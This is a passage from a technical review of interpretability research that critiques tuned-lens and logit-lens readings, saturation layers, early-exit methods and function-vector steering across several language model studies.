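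Suppose "red" is the answer to 40% of the questions about colours in the lens's training text. If the hidden state at some layer encodes only that the answer is a colour, the lens does best by giving "red" a probability of 40%. "Red" can then be the lens's top guess before the model has identified the object in the question. The lens would also guess "red" at that layer when the answer is "blue".

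*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its layer numbers are percentages of the model's depth. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" appearing in some readings at lower ranks. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58.

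They also assembled six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that neither appeared in the prompt nor was the predicted next token. The tuned lens recovered these concepts less well than the logit lens did, and on two of the sets it recovered almost none. They conclude that the tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate concept and show the output instead. This is hard to prove for a single prompt from readings alone, since a model could also reach "red" early by a shortcut that doesn't involve Mars.

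The tuned lens doesn't always repeat the final output, though. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Readings from early-to-middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the final output was. The lens was trained only on the model's own outputs, so it can't have learned the true probabilities from labels. The paper suggests that later layers shift the prediction towards patterns learned from ordinary text. Belrose and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave models worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of tuned-lens readings peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one.

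In both cases an independent standard, either the true probabilities or the correct answers, confirmed what the lens had found. An early reading's agreement with the final output doesn't provide such confirmation, because the lens is trained to produce that agreement. This training is also a problem for researchers looking for disagreement. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, looks for puzzles on which earlier layers disagree with the final output, and notes that training a lens to match the final output penalises that disagreement.

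### The bias term in Claude's early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how the tuned lens achieves its better match in early layers. Each lens has a vector for every token, and moving a hidden state in that vector's direction raises the token's score. In the logit lens these vectors are the rows of the unembedding, and in the tuned lens they are those rows multiplied by A. In layers 0–33 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cosine between the two lenses' vectors for the same token was about 0.9.

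On ordinary text, the two lenses' top tokens almost never agreed at these layers, even though that figure suggests similar readings, because the cosine compares only the matrices and leaves out b. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b from the tuned lens, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell to nearly zero. In these layers, A is therefore effectively the identity, and the tuned lens is the logit lens plus a constant. Its advantage in predicting the output comes from the constant alone, which they describe as "ignoring the input".

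The lens adds the same correction b to h for every prompt, so the reading still depends on the prompt through h. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that neither lens gives meaningful readings at these depths. The same holds for their own Jacobian lens, which estimates a hidden state's average effect on later outputs.

A constant can improve the score because of how the training objective works. Imagine a lens that has to give the same probabilities q for every prompt. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on q, its average KL divergence from the model's outputs is

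−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is again the model's average probability for token v. This is smallest when q equals p. The best lens that knows nothing about the prompt therefore reproduces the model's average output, which should be close to how often each token occurs in text. It would have no token bias by Belrose and colleagues' measure, and its top token would always be the same very common one.

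There is also a simple way for a single vector to produce such probabilities. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, searched the unembeddings of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models for a vector d with

softmax( unembedding × d ) ≈ frequency of each token in the training text

They found such a direction, d, in every model family they examined. In the Pythia models, it was absent before training and appeared within a few thousand steps. Adding more of d to a hidden state raises the scores of common tokens together. The models also use this direction without intervention. In their final hidden states, the amount of d was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and rose again when they switched to an unrelated article halfway through.

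Liu and colleagues did not measure early layers or the constants of a tuned lens. If the constant b pointed partly along d, the lens would output common tokens even if the early hidden state contained no guess. b also stands in for what later layers add on average, so a preference for common tokens in a layer 1 reading could be one that the model doesn't add until layer 20. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* suggests that constant terms probably both align coordinates and encode prior expectations like this preference, and calls separating the two an open problem.

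The plain logit lens can have a milder form of the same problem, because the final step of some models also contains a constant. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 forum post by a self-described beginner, found a correlation of 0.66 in GPT-2 small between this constant's effect on each token and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Subtracting the constant changed the median rank of the model's final choice at the first layer from 43 to 910, out of 50,257 tokens. The original rank was therefore mostly due to common tokens scoring high on every prompt, rather than to the first layer already predicting the output.

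### Frequent tokens as early guesses

The largest claim based on early tuned-lens readings is Gupta and colleagues' proposal that early layers produce rough predictions, which later layers refine. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B Wikipedia passages cut off at random points, and sorted the top token at each layer by its frequency. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the readings at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Later layers replaced almost 80% of the early readings of these ten tokens, and nearly all of the early readings outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

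Gupta and colleagues suggest that early layers predict common words because they have too little context to do better, and that this strategy emerges naturally from training. But training rewards a language model only for its final output. The tuned lens is trained directly to make good predictions from layer 1, and the best prediction without context is a common token. The readings could therefore look the same whether the guess comes from the model or from the lens.

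Gupta and colleagues recognised that the lens might favour frequent tokens, and made three arguments against this explanation:

- The average probability that the tuned lens gives each token in early layers matches the average in the model's final output. The lens therefore doesn't give frequent tokens too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored the prompt completely would pass this check perfectly, since reproducing the average output is its best strategy.
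- They retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers. This is evidence that its high rank doesn't depend on its own weight in the loss. It doesn't rule out the bias term, because a constant that the lens learned from other common tokens could raise "the" as well. The single frequency direction that Liu and colleagues found in Pythia makes this likely.
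- Frequent tokens dominate only the early layers, although the same objective trains the lens at every layer. But a constant should matter most where the hidden state says least about the output, which is also in the early layers. In Claude, too, the bias term explained the difference between the lenses only in the first third of the network.

The checks therefore don't answer the bias-term objection, and one of Gupta and colleagues' own comparisons is consistent with it. With the logit lens, most early readings were tokens outside the thousand most frequent, the opposite of the tuned-lens result. They attribute this to the fact that the logit lens can't decode early layers. But if A is close to the identity in these models, as it is in Claude, the two lenses differ only in b, and the frequent tokens come from b.

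However, nobody has shown that it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not one of the four models that Gupta and colleagues studied, and its tuned lens is different too. Early readings in smaller models also seem to depend on the prompt. A lens that always gave the same token would match the final output only as often as the model outputs that token. The ten most frequent tokens together make up a third of Pythia's predictions, so any one of them probably makes up less than 20%, yet about 20% of early readings of frequent tokens survived to the end. In the 12-layer model studied in *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens gave the correct next token 9.0% of the time at layer 0. Always guessing "the" would be right about half as often if the word makes up 4–5% of the text, as it does in Wikipedia. After "Abraham", the readings were "Lincoln" from layer 0 on, which a lens that always gave the same token could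 match only by giving "Lincoln" for every prompt.

The objection also applies to Gupta and colleagues' finding that determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. They conclude that function words need less computation, but a lens that favours "the" on every prompt would produce the same pattern. Their results on facts with several tokens are harder to explain this way. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, the first token reached the top at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12. A constant that favours common words would not make the last part of a name appear so much earlier than the first.

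Their patching experiment, which didn't use the lens, tested when a model settles on the valid answers to a multiple-choice question rather than whether it starts with common words. The lens readings also put the shift to valid answers too late in one of the four models, Llama3-8B. This happened because "neutral" was among the top readings for sentiment questions although it was not a valid answer, and a lowercase letter sometimes took the place of a multiple-choice option.

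A more direct test would be to repeat the frequency counts without b, and again with each hidden state replaced by the average over many prompts. If common tokens still dominate without b, the early layers themselves make them more likely. If the average state gives the same common tokens, those readings don't depend on the prompt. Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lenses that Belrose and colleagues had released for these models, so other researchers could run both tests without training new ones.

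## When the top prediction stops changing before the last layer

The term "saturation", for the point after which the top token no longer changes, comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022). In one of the paper's examples, an MLP's update moves "dog" from third place, behind "cow" and "cat", to first, where it stays until the last layer.

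The table below gives made-up logit-lens readings for "The Space Needle is in the city of" in an eight-layer model:

| Layer | First | Second | Third | Score of "Seattle" minus score of "London" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | a | of | −2.0 |
| 2 | the | London | a | −1.5 |
| 3 | Seattle | London | the | +0.5 |
| 4 | London | Seattle | the | −0.1 |
| 5 | Seattle | London | Portland | +0.1 |
| 6 | Seattle | Portland | London | +4.0 |
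| 7 | Seattle | Portland | Tacoma | +4.5 |
| 8 | Seattle | Portland | Tacoma | +4.6 |

The saturation layer is the smallest l for which

top(l) = top(l+1) = … = top(L)

In this example, the top prediction stops changing at layer 5, although "Seattle" first reached the top at layer 3. In real models, the gap between these two layers varies with the prompt. Kongmanee (2025) measured this gap on questions about a set of documents in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the right token reached the top about as early as usual but took more layers to become final.

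Every layer after layer 5 gives the same top token, so an engineer could stop at layer 5 and get the same word. In that sense, layer 5 might be called the decision layer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) describes such a layer as the one where the model "commits to its answer".

The last column of the table shows a problem with this description. At layer 5, "Seattle" leads by only 0.1, which the softmax turns into a probability 1.1 times that of "London", so the two are almost equally likely. The top token last changes at layer 5, but layer 6 adds most of the final lead and raises the ratio to about 55. The ratio makes no difference if the model always outputs its top token, but a model that samples from its probabilities would output "London" nearly as often as "Seattle" if it stopped at layer 5.

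Saturation can also be identified only by checking later layers, because a token can rank first and then lose its place, as "Seattle" does after layer 3. The saturation layer depends on the lens as well. A tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it can place saturation earlier than the logit lens does.

### Tokens that settle in order

In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) asked what a transformer does after its top token saturates. They extended the definition of saturation to lower ranks, so the second-ranked token saturates at the layer from which it stays in second place. In the table, the tokens ranked first, second and third saturate at layers 5, 6 and 7.

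They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and tracked the top five tokens. To leave room for later changes, they kept only cases where the top token had stopped changing within the first 85% of layers. This rule would exclude their own example, in which "toy", "ball" and "ribbon" settle at layers 44, 45 and 46 of 48, all past the cutoff.

On average, the tokens settled in order of their final rank. To measure how strict this order was, the researchers compared the saturation layers of every pair of top tokens and calculated

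τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C counts the pairs in which the higher-ranked token settled first, and D counts all other pairs, including ties. The average was 0.187, which means that about 59% of pairs were in order. Because ties count against the order, this is further above chance than it looks. Still, τ was positive for only 67% of tokens, so settling in order is a tendency with many exceptions. An image classifier and the speech recogniser Whisper showed similar tendencies, with averages of 0.149 and 0.210.

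Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, determining the top-ranked token first, then the second-ranked, and so on. A linear classifier identified which of five tasks the model was on from a single hidden state with 91.4% accuracy, where chance is 20%. They balanced the layers across tasks so that the classifier couldn't rely on depth alone. But a hidden state also contains the size of the top token's lead, and a token with a large lead has probably settled. The classifier could therefore do well by detecting the lead, even if the model has no series of tasks.

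They also intervened on 200 pairs of nearby positions where GPT2-XL ended with the same top token but the prediction saturated at least ten layers apart. In one text, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", saturating at layer 25 for "wanted" and layer 40 for "the". When they fed the layer-25 output for "wanted" into layer 26 at "the", "artist" saturated at layer 26. Hidden states from the saturation layer or later often caused this immediate saturation, but states from earlier layers almost never did.

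The researchers interpret this as a switch that makes the later layers keep the top token fixed. A simpler explanation is that the transplanted state already had "artist" on top, and the later layers left it there, as they had in the original run. Both positions led to "artist", so the intervention changed when the answer settled but not the answer itself. Testing where the model decides its output would require pairs with different final tokens.

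There is better evidence that the layers after saturation do useful work. When GPT2-XL's top token was wrong, its second token was right 32% of the time if that token had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17% of the time if it was still changing at the last layer. This may be because texts in which the second token settles early are easier to predict, but a measure based only on the top token would miss the difference.

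### Saturation in an untrained network

Lioubashevski and colleagues repeated the analysis on a GPT2-XL with random weights. Its top tokens, up to the fourth, also tended to settle in order. The average τ was lower, at 0.082, but statistically significant. Only three tasks occurred often enough to test, so chance accuracy was 33.3%, and the classifier identified the task in 86.1% of cases. The researchers conclude that the order is intrinsic to the transformer architecture.

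This result weakens the case for calling the saturation layer a decision layer. An untrained network has learned nothing, so its top token is arbitrary. If its predictions also saturate, and in the same order, neither saturation nor the order is enough to show that a trained model has reached a decision.

A running sum can produce saturation by chance. Suppose that only two tokens compete, and that every layer adds a random amount to the difference between their scores, favouring neither. A standard result on random walks implies that in about half of all runs, the top token last changes in the first half of the network. Each late layer in those runs still influences the outcome as much as each early one.

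Chance could also produce the order in which the ranks settle. With tens of thousands of independent, normally distributed scores, the gap between first and second place is on average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Late updates of a given size would therefore change the lower ranks more often than the top one. Real scores aren't independent, and Lioubashevski and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also leave open which parts of the transformer produce the order.

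Training strengthens the order and determines which token ranks first. A claim about decisions would need to be based on such differences between trained and untrained networks, or on an intervention that changes the answer.

### From growing similarity to growing probability

Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, connect saturation to the similarity of hidden states. They measured the cosine between each layer's hidden state and the last layer's, for one input at a time and after subtracting the average over all inputs. In DeiT-S, a small image classifier, this cosine rose with depth. So did accuracy when they applied the last-layer classifier, the counterpart of the unembedding, to earlier layers. They offer two theorems to explain this:

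- The similarity to the final hidden state increases from layer to layer.
- When that similarity increases, so does the probability that the last-layer classifier gives to the final answer.

If both hold, an answer that reaches the top will stay there, which would explain saturation.

The first theorem rests on the geodesic assumption. It states that a transformer trained with weight decay moves its hidden states from their starting positions to their final ones along the shortest path. For a single input, that is a straight line in equal steps:

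h(l) = (1 − l/L) h(0) + (l/L) h(L)

If the first and last states have the same length and are perpendicular, a state a quarter of the way along the straight line between them has a cosine of 0.32 with the last state. The cosine is 0.71 halfway along and 0.95 at three quarters.

If the hidden state followed a straight path, that alone would practically guarantee saturation. Ignoring normalisation, every token's score would also move in a straight line from its first value to its last, so any two tokens could swap places at most once. In the table, "Seattle" takes the lead, loses it to "London" and regains it, which could not happen on a straight path. Kongmanee's results suggest that the right token does lose and regain the lead in real models.

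The assumption also conflicts with Lombardo and colleagues' finding that updates are nearly perpendicular to the hidden state at all depths. On a straight path, every layer adds the same vector, and that vector can be perpendicular to the hidden state at one depth at most. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold exactly and that some inputs may not show a steady rise.

If the assumption fails, the first theorem no longer guarantees that similarity grows. The second could still apply wherever similarity does grow, but it assumes neural collapse. Under neural collapse, all inputs with the same answer end in nearly the same final state, the answers' directions are spread evenly, and the classifier's vector for each answer points in that answer's direction. A hidden state that moves closer to the final state therefore also moves closer to the classifier's vector for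 the final answer.

Spreading K directions evenly in this sense takes at least K − 1 dimensions. The condition therefore cannot hold exactly for GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or for DeiT-S on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 384 dimensions.

The proof in the conference submission, *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025), also assumes that neighbouring hidden states have the same length, and that each update points in the final answer's direction, apart from components that affect no score. This rules out a layer that promotes a rival answer. Without that restriction, similarity can grow while the right answer loses its lead. Take three successive states of equal length, in a model that scores "Seattle" by the second coordinate and "Portland" by the third:

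| Hidden state | Cosine with the final state | Top token |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 4) | 0.90 | Seattle |
| (10, 1, 2) | 0.99 | Portland |
| (10, 2, 1), final | 1.00 | Seattle |

Even if every assumption held, the theorems would describe what the last-layer classifier predicts from each hidden state. They don't predict what the remaining layers would output if someone altered that state, so they can't identify the layer that causes the answer.

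An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows how much saturation depends on reading hidden states with the last-layer classifier. They trained a 12-layer DeiT-S so that this classifier would give the right answer from every layer's hidden state, with more weight on later layers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, an ordinary model's training accuracy kept rising until layer 12, while the new model reached a comparable level at about layer 7. The answer became readable about five layers earlier on the same task because training had rewarded it. Most of this evidence comes from images, though they also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 in this way and illustrated saturation in Llama 3 with individual prompts.

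### Right and wrong answers settle at similar depths

If saturation marked a decision, we might expect saturation to come later on questions that are hard for the model. Kim and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens on five models, using multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They compared only the scores of the answer letters and recorded the saturation layer, which they call the prediction depth. They classed wrong answers as uncertain.

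On average, the probability of the chosen letter jumped at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though wrong answers tended to settle slightly later. Kim and colleagues report that 97% of the correlations between being wrong and settling late were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but the 85 correlations they list give 95% and 68%. The relationship is weak in either case, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation and the highest value was 0.48.

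They conclude that models commit to an answer at certain layers, largely regardless of uncertainty. But a wrong answer is a rough proxy for uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong or guess correctly. The jump could also occur where the model converts a choice it has already made into an answer letter. In that case, it would occur at the same depth for easy and hard questions, and readings restricted to the letters could not show the earlier choice.

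Kim and colleagues suggest that more capable models may adapt their depth more. The difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets that a model answered well, but this trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and the larger models did not show it.

### Correct answers that later layers overturn

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied cases where the right answer appears partway through the network and then disappears. They gave 11 models worked examples of a classification task with either correct labels or consistently wrong ones, such as vegetables labelled "sport". They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer.

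In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were correct or wrong. It then diverged sharply at what the paper calls a critical layer, which was the same on almost all datasets for a given model. In the 28-layer GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with wrong ones.

Halawi and colleagues then removed parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured average accuracy over 14 datasets:

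| Part removed after layer 16 | Accuracy with wrong examples | Accuracy with correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Removing all the later layers sends the layer-16 hidden state straight to the unembedding, which is what the logit lens does, so it isn't an independent check on the lens. Removing only the late attention heads is a better test, because the later MLPs still run. In GPT-J, this raised accuracy by almost as much, which is good evidence that the model's late attention heads change correct answers to wrong ones. In GPT-NeoX, removing the late heads didn't improve accuracy (44.4%, against 45.2% for the full model).

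Halawi and colleagues also looked for individual attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing five such heads narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 38.9%, and had a negligible effect when the examples were correct.

In cases where the correct label ranked first at layer 16 but later heads replaced it, the saturation layer must come after layer 16, in the region where removing heads changes the answer. In these cases, the saturation layer is a better guide to what caused the output than the layer where an answer first appears, although the ablation was needed to show this.

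### Stopping early

Saturation has a practical use regardless of where the model decides its output, because the remaining layers can be skipped once the top token has settled. Saturation can't be confirmed until the last layer has run, so early-exit methods have to predict it from other signals. Geva and colleagues predicted saturation from the strongest MLP contributions at each layer and saved 20% of the computation on average. In Gupta and colleagues' readings, the top token at layer 10 was almost twice as likely to match the final token when the final token was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective.

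Lioubashevski and colleagues compared several signals for stopping early in GPT2-XL, including the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers. Stopping once this similarity passed 0.986 gave the correct next word only 25.6% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.995 increased accuracy to 37.5%, but the model ran almost all of its layers. High similarity between neighbouring layers was therefore a poor sign that the prediction had settled. Stopping when their task classifier detected the second task gave 40.0% accuracy and a speed-up of about 19%.

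When a prompt is misleading, an early exit can be more accurate than the full model. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the pattern of overturned answers in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and used it to build a safeguard. The system stops at the first layer where one answer's probability passes a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, it answers the question again without the supplied context.

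Wynn and colleagues use a calibration set to choose a threshold that keeps the system's average performance within a set amount of the model's performance without any context, or better. They report speed-ups of more than 50% over earlier methods with the same kind of guarantee. The guarantee depends on new questions and contexts coming from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it may not hold for kinds of misleading prompts missing from that set.

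## Steering vectors that work where the logit lens finds no answer

Early exit depends on a lens finding the answer before the last layer. Sometimes the logit lens seems to find no answer at any layer, yet adding a vector to an early hidden state makes the model answer correctly. The clearest cases involve function vectors, which researchers extract from prompts containing worked examples.

In a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the examples show that the task is to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged the last token's hidden state over many such prompts and added the average to prompts without examples. At layer 12 of the 28-layer GPT-J, this made the model produce the opposite of a new word 24.3% of the time. They then built a stronger vector from the outputs of attention heads. To choose the heads, they shuffled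 the answers in the examples, restored one head's usual output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects (ten in GPT-J). On prompts without examples, adding it at layer 9 raised GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

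Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, uses a simpler recipe:

function vector = average h(l) with worked examples − average h(l) without them

Both averages cover the same 15 inputs, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of what is specific to those inputs and leave what the examples add. Nadaf then adds a multiple of the resulting vector to h(l) on a prompt without examples.

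### Steerable and decodable tasks

Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, six models in all, on 12 tasks. The tasks included opposites, capitals, plurals, the colours of objects and the first letters of words. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =". For each template, Nadaf tried a range of layers and steering strengths and kept the best accuracy.

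The logit lens was applied to the same kind of prompt, without examples and without the vector. It succeeded on a prompt if the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. Nadaf called a task decodable if this happened for more than 10% of prompts at some layer, and steerable if steering accuracy was above 10%. The 72 combinations of task and model divide as follows:

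| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens finds no answer | 10 | 1 |

In 10 of Nadaf's 72 cases, the vector could steer the task but the lens could not decode the answer. Nadaf had expected to find the opposite pattern, which appeared in only 3 cases, all on Mistral. The most striking of the 10 is naming capitals in the base version of Llama, where adding a vector at layer 4 gave a steering accuracy of 0.880, though the lens score never exceeded 0.056. Nadaf concludes that function vectors carry instructions for a computation and work through parts of the hidden state that the unembedding cannot read.

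Steering results vary a lot between models, so six models is a small sample. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models and found that many showed no improvement.

### Why the totals differ

Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which rescales each coordinate of the hidden state and adds a constant but cannot mix coordinates. It closed only 1 of 14 gaps, raising the score for first letters in instruction-tuned Llama from 0.047 to 0.128. For capitals in base Llama, the score stayed at 0.056.

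The total is 14 here and 10 in the table above, apparently because of one task, rewriting a sentence with the opposite sentiment. For the table, Nadaf scored this task by checking whether the hidden state leaned towards positive or negative words, rather than looking for the first token of the answer. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a model would almost always pass the 10% threshold, as base Mistral did with 0.417. The tuned-lens comparison seems to use the first-token rule for every task. Under that rule the sentiment task stops being decodable in five models, which adds four cases to the 10 and removes one from the 3. The paper doesn't give this explanation, but it fits the counts for each model.

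Nadaf's counts of 10 cases that are steerable but not decodable and 3 that are decodable but not steerable also depend on how steering success is measured. The paper defines a steerable task by its average accuracy over the eight templates, but the counts match the accuracy of the best template. Using the averages would change the counts to 9 and 8. That may understate steering relative to the lens, because the lens scores also appear to come from the best template. Even so, the imbalance is less certain than the reported counts suggest.

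### Steered and unsteered runs

A more serious problem is that the lens is applied to unsteered runs, while the steering test measures steered ones. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own output, so it should not find the capital there if the unsteered model isn't about to name it. The tuned lens has the same limitation. Nadaf trained it to reproduce the last hidden state of unsteered prompts, so even a perfect version would only recover what the unsteered model was going to say.

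The two tests are also scored differently. The lens test checks for one particular token in the next position, while the steering test lets the model generate up to five tokens for most tasks and checks for the answer anywhere in them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B, with a vector for "Paris" added, continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Nadaf's steering test would count that as a success, but the lens test would do so only if "Paris" had been among the ten most probable tokens immediately after "in".

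Four of Nadaf's results for capitals in base Llama help to separate these two effects:

| What Nadaf measured | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capital appears in the generated text | 0.08 | 0.665 on average, 0.880 for the best template |
| Lens ranks its first token in the top ten, at the best layer | 0.056 | 0.078 |

Without the vector, the capital seldom appears in either the model's output or the logit-lens reading. The main reported gap, 0.880 against 0.056, is between the model's output with the vector and the lens reading without it, so it mostly measures how much the vector changes the model's behaviour.

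When the lens is applied to the steered runs, its score is still only 0.078, which seems to restore the gap. (The paper also describes this number as an increase, in which case the score could be as high as 0.134.) But Nadaf reports it as the maximum over all later layers, which should include the last one, where the capital would have ranked first if the model had produced it as the next token. The model must therefore usually have produced something else first, such as a line break or another word, or produced the capital as a different token from the one the test checks. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and Nadaf's test checks only one.

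The lens may also have been applied incorrectly. In some models, Billa's lens accuracy falls to nearly zero at the last layer, where a correctly applied lens gives the model's output. If those models answer many of the questions correctly, the near-zero accuracy must be an error. Billa attributes the fall to a mismatch in the normalisation step.

The differences between the two tests could therefore account for the whole gap in the capitals case. They also explain much of the evidence elsewhere:

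- In instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the lens score by up to 0.918 for colours and 0.614 for synonyms. The lens can find these answers once the model is going to give them, which accounts for two of the 10 cases.
- Three of the 10 cases involve first letters, where the answer is a single character. If the match ignores case, as it seems to, the output "the letter" would count as correct for "table" because it contains a "t". In instruction-tuned Gemma, five worked examples lowered accuracy on this task from 0.41 to 0.15, while steering raised it to 0.748. This suggests that the score depends on more than whether the model names the right letter.

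Nadaf instead proposes that steering vectors write answers into Mistral's hidden states but redirect attention or MLPs in Llama and Gemma. The evidence is that steering changed the lens scores a great deal in Mistral but hardly at all in the Llama and Gemma cases where the lens had found no answer. The proposal may be true of the middle layers, but a next-token answer has to be readable at the last layer whatever the mechanism, so the lens's failure to find one there needs another explanation. The split also doesn't follow model families exactly, since the lens score for capitals rose by only 0.078 in Mistral.

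A stricter scoring rule for steering would resolve much of this disagreement. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) counts a function vector as successful if the right answer becomes the most probable next token. Under that rule, whenever steering succeeds, the logit lens would also find the answer at the last layer of the steered run. Researchers could then ask how many layers earlier the answer becomes readable.

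### Nonlinear probes as a check

The logit lens can miss an answer that is present in another form, so Nadaf also trained probes, small two-layer networks that predict the answer from the hidden state. Each probe had to score at least 0.05 higher than a control trained on shuffled answers. The probes found the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. The clearest case was first letters in instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe scored 0.912, its control 0.346 and the lens 0.081. For capitals in base Llama, the best probe scored 0.396 at layer 2, against 0.125 for its control, but the test set had only about 18 countries.

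These five results show that the logit lens can miss information that another reader can recover, though not that the model uses it.

The probes were a poor test of Nadaf's claim that the other five cases are invisible to every decoder tried. Three of the five involve colours, and the answers include only about eight colours, so a probe that always listed all of them would almost always have the right one in its top ten. The real probes and their controls both scored above 0.8, which leaves hardly any room for a difference.

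The probes also failed on tasks where the lens succeeded. For plurals in base Gemma, the lens scored 0.800 and the probe 0.000. This is probably because each probe learned its own output layer from scratch and was tested on new words. If "helmets" never appeared as an answer in training, the probe could not learn which output stands for it. The lens uses the unembedding, which already has a row for every token.

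Billa's nonlinear probe avoids this problem. It adds a learned correction to the hidden state and then applies the model's own unembedding. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," in the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the probe scored 0.91 at layer 5, while the logit lens scored zero until layer 18. However, Billa reports no control task for this probe, so it might have learned to output "Thursday" when the hidden state encodes only "Wednesday".

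This kind of probe makes it easier to find answers that are decodable but not steerable, at least at a given layer. On the same sequences, the probe could decode most answers as early as layer 5, but steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect. Whether decodable answers are also steerable therefore depends on the decoder, the layer and the type of vector.

### Vectors for tasks and vectors for answers

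Even without Nadaf's lens scores, we can tell that a function vector carries an instruction rather than an answer. The vector for capitals is the same whether the prompt asks about France or Japan, so it cannot contain the answer to either. The rest of the network has to combine it with the name of the country to produce the answer.

Todd and colleagues tested what else such a vector contains by applying the unembedding to it directly. The vector for capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", while the one for translating English into French gave nonsense. They then built new vectors that matched the originals only on the 100 highest-scoring tokens. With these, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for opposites and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. The list of likely answers therefore helps some function vectors work, but is usually not enough on its own. Nadaf's vectors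 gave mostly incoherent tokens even when steering accuracy was above 0.90.

Function vectors also have to enter the network early enough for later layers to act on them. Todd and colleagues found strong effects in the early and middle layers and a sharp drop in the late ones. In base Llama, Nadaf's best steering layer for capitals averaged 6.5 across templates. Where the lens could decode an answer at all, it usually began to do so between layers 22 and 36, and the median gap between the best steering layer and the first readable one was 12 layers. A change at a layer where the lens finds no answer can therefore still determine which task the model performs, though this doesn't show that the model normally chooses the task at that layer.

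In contrast, Billa found that vectors for particular answers generally had stronger steering effects on question sets where the lens was more accurate. Billa made each vector by taking the average hidden state on prompts with one answer, such as "Spanish", and subtracting the average on prompts with other answers. Across 24 sets of questions with two possible answers each, the highest lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect, depending on the model. Some of this correlation comes from sets where both were close to zero. Among sets with a lens accuracy above 0.1, it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. The vector that made Gemma-2-2B place Big Ben in Paris worked at layer 22, where some answers were already readable with the lens, but had no effect at layer 13, where none were.

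## Calendar arithmetic and the layer at which interventions change the output

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that even within one simple task, calendar arithmetic, some interventions change the output when applied in early layers and others when applied in late layers. They conclude that a network first processes context and then forms a prediction, a coarser division than Lad and colleagues' four stages.

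### Three ways to turn May into August

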